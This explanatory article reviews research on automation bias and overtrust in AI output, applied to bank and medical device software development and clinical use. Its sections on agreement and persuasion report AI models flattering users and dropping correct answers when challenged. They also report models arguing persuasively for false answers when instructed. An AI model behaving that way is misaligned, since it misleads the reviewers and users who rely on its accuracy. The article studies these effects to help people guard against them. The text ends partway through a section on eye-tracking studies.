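# Automation bias and uncritical trust in AI output in banking and medical device software

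## What is automation bias, and why does it matter in banks and medical devices?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists described it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection. It matters to banks and medical device makers because their developers now use AI to build software, and bank employees and clinicians act on the output of AI in finished products. A person usually has to approve the output at some point, but that approval adds little if the person gives it only because the machine is normally right.

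Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a one-way street past a no-entry sign in plain view. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when someone types "form" for "from" and posts the letter because the spellchecker underlined nothing. Omission errors are hard to guard against because there is no advice on the screen to doubt.

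A related idea is complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has usually worked. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of the research on trust, Lee and See (2004) cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Such complacency easily leads to omission errors. Commission errors can occur even when people are paying attention, because they can look at contrary evidence and still accept the machine's output.

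The remedy is what Lee and See call calibrated trust, in which a person's trust matches what the system can actually do. Trust above that level (overtrust) leads people to rely on the system where it fails, while trust below it (distrust) leads them to reject good help, so trusting machines less across the board would not solve the problem. Trust also has to be calibrated for each task. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input, handles database queries well and interest calculations badly. A reviewer who trusts the agent equally on both will trust it too little on the queries, too much on the calculations, or both.

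Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so someone can doubt a system and still rely on it.

### The cockpit studies

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted human interaction with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a system that could help, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event it is meant to detect is. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and an alarm wrongly flags one honest payment in a hundred, staff will see about a hundred false alarms for every real fraud, and they will learn to dismiss the alarms. Abuse occurs when designers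 and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people around it, leaving them only the work that hasn't been automated. A developer whose job has been reduced to approving an AI agent's code may be in that position.

The term automation bias comes from the work of Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA Ames and San Jose State University, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through. They had professional pilots fly simulated flights that contained opportunities for these errors.

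A companion experiment with students shows the effect most cleanly because its control group had no automation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes 80 undergraduates who each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. The flights included 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave directions for responding. The experimenter told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

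On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a direction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six directions on average. One student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. The aid made responses more accurate on ordinary events but less accurate on the few where it was wrong or silent, and an average score hides that harm almost completely. A bank or hospital that judges an AI tool by the overall accuracy of the staff who use it could miss the same pattern.

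The students, if anything, underestimated the aid. It gave notice of 94 percent of events, and they guessed about 81 percent. Their scepticism did not make them look at the gauges when it mattered. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation within a group of about forty, so it cannot show whether the attitude or the errors came first.

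Skitka reports that a parallel simulation at NASA Ames also found the bias in two-person crews of pilots, not only in students doing a low-stakes joystick task for course credit. Her own next experiment, with 144 students, tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest in pairs, and pairs made as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directions made no difference, nor did telling the students that they must check every direction. Students who had heard about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong directions, on average 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

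In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias. They argued that the two overlap and that both come from how people divide their attention, especially when several tasks compete for it. In their account, experts are as susceptible as novices, and neither practice nor simple instructions eliminate the problem. This is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on an experienced reviewer as the safeguard.

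### Does it carry over to AI?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, concludes that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". Earlier findings might not have applied to these tools, because a cockpit aid of the 1990s announced gauge readings, whereas a current AI model writes paragraphs, programs and diagnoses. The report cites evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and from everyday writing. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views.

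In the largest experiment they describe, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held a favourable attitude towards AI. The effort finding applies directly to software review, where accepting a change often takes one click, while rejecting it means explaining why and perhaps rewriting it.

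Bengio and colleagues caution that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and long-term studies are even scarcer. There is good evidence that the bias occurs with AI tools, but a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

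*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels. The first is the user, whose beliefs about what a system can do may not match what it can do. The paper's example is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The second is technical design, where a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits shows that the interface can mislead even highly trained pilots. The third is the organisation. The US Army and Navy ran broadly similar missile defence systems, but the Army's rules and training favoured trusting the machine while the Navy's favoured trusting the crew, and accidents happened under both approaches.

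In a bank, the three levels are what a fraud analyst knows about the scoring model, how the screen presents the score, and how many cases the analyst must clear per hour. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an output before it takes effect, cannot prevent all errors.

### Two routes into a product

AI output can reach a customer or a patient through the people who build the software. Developers ask AI for code, tests, written requirements, and the risk file, in which a device maker lists what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. The person at risk of automation bias here is a developer, a tester or a quality manager. The patient never sees the AI and may be using a device that contains none.

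AI can also be part of the product. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has marked a suspected tumour, or a loan officer may read an AI summary of an applicant's accounts. Here the person at risk of automation bias is the user, who decides about one patient or applicant at a time.

Automation bias causes harm differently in code review and in clinical use. A reviewer who approves a faulty line of code without proper scrutiny does so once, but the fault ships in every copy of the software. Perhaps months pass before anyone is harmed, which gives other checks a chance to find the fault. A clinician who accepts a wrong AI reading affects one patient, often within minutes and with no later check, and may face the same choice dozens of times in a shift. A single product can have both problems, since developers may use a coding agent to build the software that shows a clinician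 an AI reading.

### From requirement to release

Software for a regulated product goes through several steps before anyone uses it. An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The hospital needs a pump that prevents a tired nurse from programming an overdose. The manufacturer turns this need into a written requirement, such as that the pump must reject any rate above a stated maximum. Designers decide where the software stores the maximum and what the screen shows when the pump rejects a rate. A developer writes the code, a colleague reviews it, testers check it against the requirement, and someone with authority releases it.

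Verification and validation are different checks that run through these steps, though programmers often use the terms interchangeably. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, distinguishes them in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Verification is evidence that the output of each phase of development meets the requirements for that phase, and its methods include testing and inspecting code and documents. Validation is evidence that the specifications themselves "conform to user needs and intended uses".

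Suppose the pump's requirement sets a single maximum rate, suited to adults. The code enforces that limit and passes every test, so verification is complete. On a children's ward, the pump will still accept a dangerous rate. Only validation, which checks the pump against what the hospital needed, can expose the fault.

Automation bias can enter at any of these steps. If an AI system drafts the requirement and leaves out children, a reviewer may approve it because everything it does say is correct. This is an omission error. If a coding agent confuses millilitres per hour with millilitres per minute and the reviewer accepts the code, that is a commission error. If the same agent then writes the tests from its own code, the tests may treat the wrong unit as correct. A fault that passes every check and reaches the released product is called an escaped defect.

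Device software remains at risk after release. The FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, or 79 percent, a change made after the product's first release introduced the defect. The figures predate AI coding, but coding agents make these later, smaller edits easier, so a reviewer is likely to see more of them.

In 2002, the FDA acknowledged that testing has to stop at some point and that developers cannot easily tell when they have enough evidence. It repeated the point in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which says that testing alone is often insufficient to establish that software is fit for its intended use. That guidance covers the software, including AI tools, that manufacturers use to make devices and run their quality systems. For software in the device itself,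 the FDA still refers manufacturers to the 2002 guidance.

OCC (2024) is a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. The bulletin introduces a handbook for examiners on how banks develop, acquire and maintain their systems. It too treats development as a life cycle, and it also covers the risks of bought-in components.

### What a failure costs

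The University of Washington's lecture slides *Critical Systems Engineering* call a system critical if its failure could threaten human life, the system's environment or the existence of the organisation that runs it. According to the slides, failure here does not mean failure to conform to a specification, as the pump example also showed. Sommerville's *System Dependability* lists the consequences of failure as lost business, extra expense and, at worst, harm to people.

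Medical device software can injure people directly, through a wrong dose or a missed tumour. Engineers use the term "safety-critical", in its strict sense, only for systems that carry a risk of injury, which excludes most banking software. Bank supervisors refer instead to "critical operations". In standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, defines operational resilience as a bank's ability to deliver its critical operations through disruption. Which operations are critical depends on the bank and its role in the financial system, according to a companion BIS chapter, which lists technology among the assets those operations need. The losses are mainly financial, but they can spread. If a large bank's payment system stops, for example, other firms' wage and bill payments stop too.

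Faulty financial software can harm people too, despite the narrower label. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system, which did not use AI, showed money missing from branch accounts. Those who relied on it trusted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

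## Why do people trust fluent AI output?

People trust fluent AI output largely because good writing has usually been a sign that the writer knew the subject and took care. Fluent output is easy to read, whether or not it is correct. People also tend to trust output because checking it takes much more effort than accepting it, and a run of correct answers makes the next check seem unnecessary. Those who only approve a machine's proposal may not feel responsible for the result. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Researchers have measured how people respond to polished writing and a good track record, but much of the evidence on effort and responsibility comes from people's accounts of their own work.

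### Polish as a sign of care

Reviewers cannot check every line of a long document equally closely, so they look for signs of trouble. In a document written by a person, many of those signs are easy to see. A misspelt drug name or a table that does not add up suggests that the author was in a hurry, and a vague paragraph suggests that the author did not understand the point. These signs are useful because the same person's attention goes into both the wording and the content.

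With a language model, that link is much weaker. The model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and developers train it further towards answers that people prefer. Both steps favour clear sentences and a tidy layout, whether or not the facts are right. The same is true of code. Suppose a model writes a loan interest function that assumes a 360-day year where the contract specifies 365, so the customer pays about 1.4 percent too much interest. The function can still have sensible names, neat comments and consistent formatting, so its appearance would not alert a reviewer to the faulty line.

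Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares a language model to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports, and so knows how a diagnosis sounds. The comparison describes the reader's position well, because a right diagnosis and a wrong one would sound the same, though it understates the ability of current models, which solve many hard problems correctly. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on trust in research summaries, cites studies in which language models improved grammar and fluency but may have reduced depth or originality. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites recent work in which fluent help left people with a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning.

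*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine arguments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On the last question, human advisers persuaded participants 65 percent of the time when the assigned answer was true and 33 percent when it was false. GPT-5 persuaded them 78 percent of the time when the answer was true and 63 percent when it was false.

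Arguing for a false answer therefore cut the human advisers' success by about half and the model's by much less, although the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The transcripts contain differences that may explain this. People who had to defend an answer often invented facts, such as that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", while the model's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. Even when the model was arguing for the truth, it sometimes included a wrong detail in a sound argument. In several conversations about how smooth a billiard-ball-sized Earth would be, it gave a height for Mount Everest that was nearly four times too large. This kind of error is hard to spot in a specification because everything around it is correct.

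The argument itself also had an effect. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a question that each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and had an AI system recommend the wrong answer. Seventeen percent of people switched to that answer when the system stated it in one line, compared with 42 percent when they could discuss the question with the system.

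Knowledge gave people some protection against false arguments. Across the four experiments, people who were 50 percent sure of their own answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. Among those who were 90 percent sure, the model's arguments for a true answer were about 17 percentage points more successful than its arguments for a false one. A reviewer who already knows how interest on a particular loan should work can check the code against that knowledge, unlike one who is learning the rule from the model's explanation.

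These experiments show how persuasive fluent argument can be when researchers instruct models to persuade and allow them to state falsehoods. Ordinary use involves less persuasion. For example, a coding agent that confuses two units has not been told to convince anyone.

### Readers' confidence and the model's

AI explanations also mislead people about how reliable an answer is, even when the AI isn't told to persuade. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their university announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

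Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and others saw trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigned internally to its answer and which users do not normally see.

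To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If people were 90 percent confident on average about 100 answers and 60 were right, the error for that group would be 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

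ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

For all three models, people's estimates of accuracy had a much larger error than the model's internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's calibration error was about 29 percentage points, and it was almost the same for those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

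Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The team picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of them. A participant used to better results from a chatbot would understandably have guessed too high.

A separate measure, discrimination, avoids most of this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

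A further experiment with 179 of the participants varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest versions. They did respond sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure", so honest wording about uncertainty may be a remedy.

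Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the models' overconfident explanations, neither of which they tested. One is that people tend to choose longer, more detailed answers, so a model trained on their choices learns to write them. The other is that a model generates its explanation after it has already given an answer, when the most likely text is text that supports that answer.

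Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, which limits what the study can show about professional reviewers. They also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82 percent of these matched the model's. When the answers differed, participants were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time, so deferring to the model was reasonable for them. A credit specialist or radiologist should be able to do better than the model on at least some cases, but would need to know which ones.

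### Agreement and tone

People can also trust an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality than other answers and expressed more trust in the model's capability and integrity.

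Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one made it mildly sycophantic, one made it strongly sycophantic, and one left its usual behavior unchanged. They then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9 percent of its answers right, the unmodified version with 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7 percent. A reviewer who questions a correct answer may therefore cause a model to abandon it, and take the model's agreement as confirmation that the answer was wrong.

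When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated their trust in the accuracy-first one at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the unmodified one. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so this does not show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked its tone.

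Several of their results showed no effect. Extra sycophancy did not improve the model's ratings, perhaps because the unmodified model was already very agreeable. People changed their opinions in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. In a separate study of 198 people who used the model's feedback to revise emails, the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. Users' approval of a tool is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy or its effect on their work.

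Obvious flattery can reduce trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants trusted the AI more and thought it more competent when it moved from criticism to moderate support, but both ratings fell when the support became excessive. People may find subtler agreement harder to resist because they do not notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning programs with an AI assistant. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant relied on it too much and did poorly, yet most participants said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

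Whether people act on AI advice seems to depend more on how competent the system appears than on how warm it is. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision before and after talking to an AI system. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted whether people followed its advice. People with more AI literacy followed it more, so familiarity with the technology does not guarantee caution.

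### The effort of checking

Even a reviewer who has doubts must decide whether checking is worth the time. Suppose an AI tool makes a mistake in one case out of 100, and a proper check takes ten minutes. A reviewer who checks every case will spend nearly 17 hours for each mistake found. As the tool improves, each remaining mistake takes longer to find, and more of the reviewer's checks find nothing. In a bank or a hospital, catching that one mistake may be well worth 17 hours, but a reviewer with a queue of cases notices the time spent checking long before seeing any benefit.

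*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that people avoid this effort. Participants judged AI-generated answers with different kinds of supporting information. Those given an explanation written by a language model accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors than those who had only a PDF to check against. The researchers suggest that when an answer was hard to validate, people preferred the easy option of accepting it. A different aid made people lean towards rejecting answers, possibly because it gave them too little information to finish the check. Difficulty in checking can therefore lead to distrust as well as overtrust, depending on what information the reviewer has.

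The largest body of evidence from real work is a survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). It covered 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. About 11 percent worked in business and financial operations and 18 percent in computing and mathematics. Each participant described three tasks, and 936 of these examples were usable. For each one, participants said whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether the AI had made the thinking take more or less effort.

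Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples (59 percent). They rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how each factor related to reported critical thinking, holding the others constant. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30 percent higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output with about 36 percent higher odds.

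A person's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence about the specific task. This fits the idea that trust has to be calibrated task by task. It also suggests that a bank would learn little from asking staff whether they trust AI in general, and more from asking how far they trust a particular tool to summarise a particular kind of account.

Participants often had practical reasons for not thinking critically. Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trust in or reliance on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said that using AI to save time left little room to think about the result. Another 58 found the output hard to inspect, for instance because they did not know the subject well enough.

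Participants also said that AI shifted their effort from gathering information to verifying it. AI saved them the least effort on evaluation, though they still reported less effort in 55 percent of the relevant examples. Some checked the output thoroughly. One nurse compared a leaflet that ChatGPT had written for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines.

These results are all self-reported. Lee and colleagues did not watch anyone work or test whether the AI's output was right, and they acknowledge that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less critical thinking. Of the participants, 72 percent were under 35, and all were regular users. The survey also cannot establish cause. Confidence in AI may lead people to think less, but people may also become confident because they have not looked closely enough to find mistakes. Some people who checked less may have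 been right to, if the tool was reliable for their task.

### After a run of correct answers

Jones and colleagues measured what people did to study how a model's track record affects reliance on it. Each participant discussed four questions with the model before a final one. The model argued for the correct answer all four times with some participants and for a wrong answer all four times with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others received no feedback. On the final question, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

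| Participant's position on the last question | Feedback on earlier answers | Adopted the model's answer after four correct ones | Adopted it after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they learned to distrust a model that kept failing, but without it they followed the consistently wrong model as readily as the consistently right one (the difference between 38 and 48 percent is within the range of chance). They did so even though they had been warned in the instructions that the model might be wrong and told to think critically.

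A good record also led people to accept the model's errors. Two-thirds of those who had seen the model answer four questions correctly then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the model gave a wrong one. People who encounter a rare error from a good system are in the same position, because they have good evidence that the system works and no sign that this answer is an exception.

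Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on GPT-5 from the start, and that they mostly lost trust after seeing errors rather than gaining it after seeing successes. This differs from the usual account of complacency, in which trust builds as a system proves itself. Of the people who disagreed with the model on the first question, 83 percent adopted its answer. After four correct answers the figure was 90 percent, which was not a significant rise. A later comparison that adjusted for how often the model had argued for the truth did find an increase, from 74 to 90 percent, but the researchers had not planned it. The experiment covered only five short conversations, so complacency could still develop over months of using the same tool at work.

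Participants' opinions of the model did not match their behaviour. Among those who received no feedback, participants with the always-wrong model reported more model errors than those with the always-right model, yet followed their model just as often. Skitka's students similarly underestimated their aid's reliability but still failed to look at the gauges. Scepticism about a tool in a staff survey is therefore weak evidence that staff check it.

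People in some jobs get much more feedback on AI mistakes than people in others. A developer whose code fails a test learns within minutes that the coding agent made a mistake. A loan officer who relies on a faulty summary may learn of it years later, when the borrower stops paying, and even then other causes could explain the default. A clinician who accepts a wrong all-clear may never hear what happened to the patient. When feedback is slow or absent, experience with the tool can make people more comfortable with it without making them better at judging it.

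### Who feels responsible

A colleague who drafts a risk file has had to think it through and can answer questions about it. If a model drafts the file, the person who approves it may be the first human to consider its contents, yet approving feels like taking on less responsibility than writing. Other checks can weaken the sense of responsibility further, because a reviewer may assume that the testers will find any fault, while the testers assume that the reviewer has read the code.

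There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with current AI tools. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, only 11 of the 319 participants said they had not thought critically because checking was not part of their job. One of them, who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns, said another part of the team handled verification and rewriting. That division of labour is sensible if those colleagues do check and know that nobody has done so already. Skitka's cockpit experiments give some support to the wider concern. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, and pairs made as many errors as individuals.

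Personal consequences seem to have the opposite effect. In the same survey, 116 participants said they had thought critically to avoid a bad outcome. One was a pharmacist who used ChatGPT to help write professional development records and double-checked them because a mistake could have led to suspension.

Having another AI system check the output may not solve the problem, because the second system can also accept false information. Liu and Gao had language models review code for security faults using notes from an analysis tool. When a note wrongly indicated that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection of real faults fell by up to 19 percentage points. The models challenged false alarms far more often than false assurances.

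## How well do developers check code written by AI?

Developers catch many faults in AI-written code, but they are poor judges of how secure the code is and how much the tool has helped them. In open-source projects, reviewers approve more of AI agents' changes as they gain experience with the agents, and the approved changes need fixing more often than human-written ones. Researchers know much less about the faults reviewers miss, because they have mostly counted comments, approvals and later repairs, which don't reveal faults that nobody has noticed.

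### Early experiments on security

In the best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant that answered each request with a short piece of code. It was based on Codex, an OpenAI coding model of the time. Another 14 people worked without the assistant, and everyone could search the web. The researchers analysed five short programming tasks, such as encrypting a message and adding a student's name and age to a database.

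The database task shows how code can work and still be unsafe. If the function pastes user input straight into a database command, an attacker can type text that the database will run as part of the command. A developer who tests the function with a few ordinary names will see it work every time.

On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who gave the assistant more specific instructions got safer code from it.

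The sample was small, and only 15 percent of participants were professionals. Results on the one task in C were mixed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment on C, in which people with an assistant produced only 10 percent more security bugs than people without one. It also cites a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5 to 27.3 percent. Much stronger models have since replaced all these tools, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

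Developers may still have been overconfident in 2024. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews from that year in which developers were confident they could catch security flaws in AI output, but their performance did not match that confidence. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because interviews measure confidence better than skill.

Some people barely check code written by AI. In "vibe coding", people describe what they want in plain language and leave most of the programming to AI, often with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications in which more than 90 percent had at least one security flaw. Without a matching audit of human-written applications, it is hard to say how much of this is due to AI.

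### Misjudging the tool's effect

Experienced developers can also misjudge how long their own work takes, even though that seems much easier to observe. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and models from Anthropic's Claude family.

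Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent, but tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had reported for each task, so the developers' overall impression contradicted their own records.

The slowdown in Becker's study is specific to its setting. The developers knew their large projects unusually well, and their tools dated from early 2025. By contrast, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated from a trial with 96 Google engineers that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

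Becker's trial is poor evidence about whether current agents slow developers down, because models have improved greatly since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks with checkable answers.

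The gap between how long developers thought their work took and how long it actually took is more relevant to automation bias. A bank that asks its developers whether a coding agent saves them time may get a confident answer that its records contradict. The trial did not measure how many faults the developers missed, but people who misjudge their working time may well misjudge how thoroughly they have checked the code.

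### How people review an agent's changes

Developers using early assistants saw each suggestion before it went into the program. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy. At the higher levels, the agent plans, writes and tests the code by itself, and a person approves only the finished result. That result is often a pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a written description, which someone merges into the shared code if the project accepts it. Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects because they keep public records of their pull requests.

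Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent were reviewed only by AI systems, and the remaining 16 percent had some human review. AI review may not make up for the lack of human review. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones.

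Human participation is similarly low in pull requests written by AI agents and by people. Duma and colleagues compared the two within the same projects and found that people took part in 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix something, compared with 2 percent on human-written changes. The records miss silent checks, since a developer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. That may be acceptable in a volunteer project, but it leaves a bank or device maker with no record of the check to show an auditor.

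Human review of AI agents' code has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14 percent, by early 2026. Projects still merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents' changes may be narrower in scope, which would be a harmless reason for the difference.

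Much of this review is not independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40 percent of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

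#### Changes with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, over about seven months in 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code.

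The agents' changes did not get smaller over this period, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. The median time to review also rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which may reflect longer queues.

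The other possibility is that the agents improved and reviewers noticed. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not measure code quality. They regard the fall in comments as evidence for habituation, but reviewers also have less to write when they find fewer problems, and an approval usually needs less explanation than a request for changes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approval with experience after allowing for the date and size of each change, but it is not independent confirmation because it draws on the same collection of pull requests. Its hand-built measures of comment wording also did not detect the decline in effort that the researchers had expected.

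These results could be consistent with the trend towards more review, because people may now review more of an agent's changes but check each one less thoroughly.

#### Time spent reading

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. The code came from human-written projects, and the researchers planted faults in it. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and varied the labels so that some people saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

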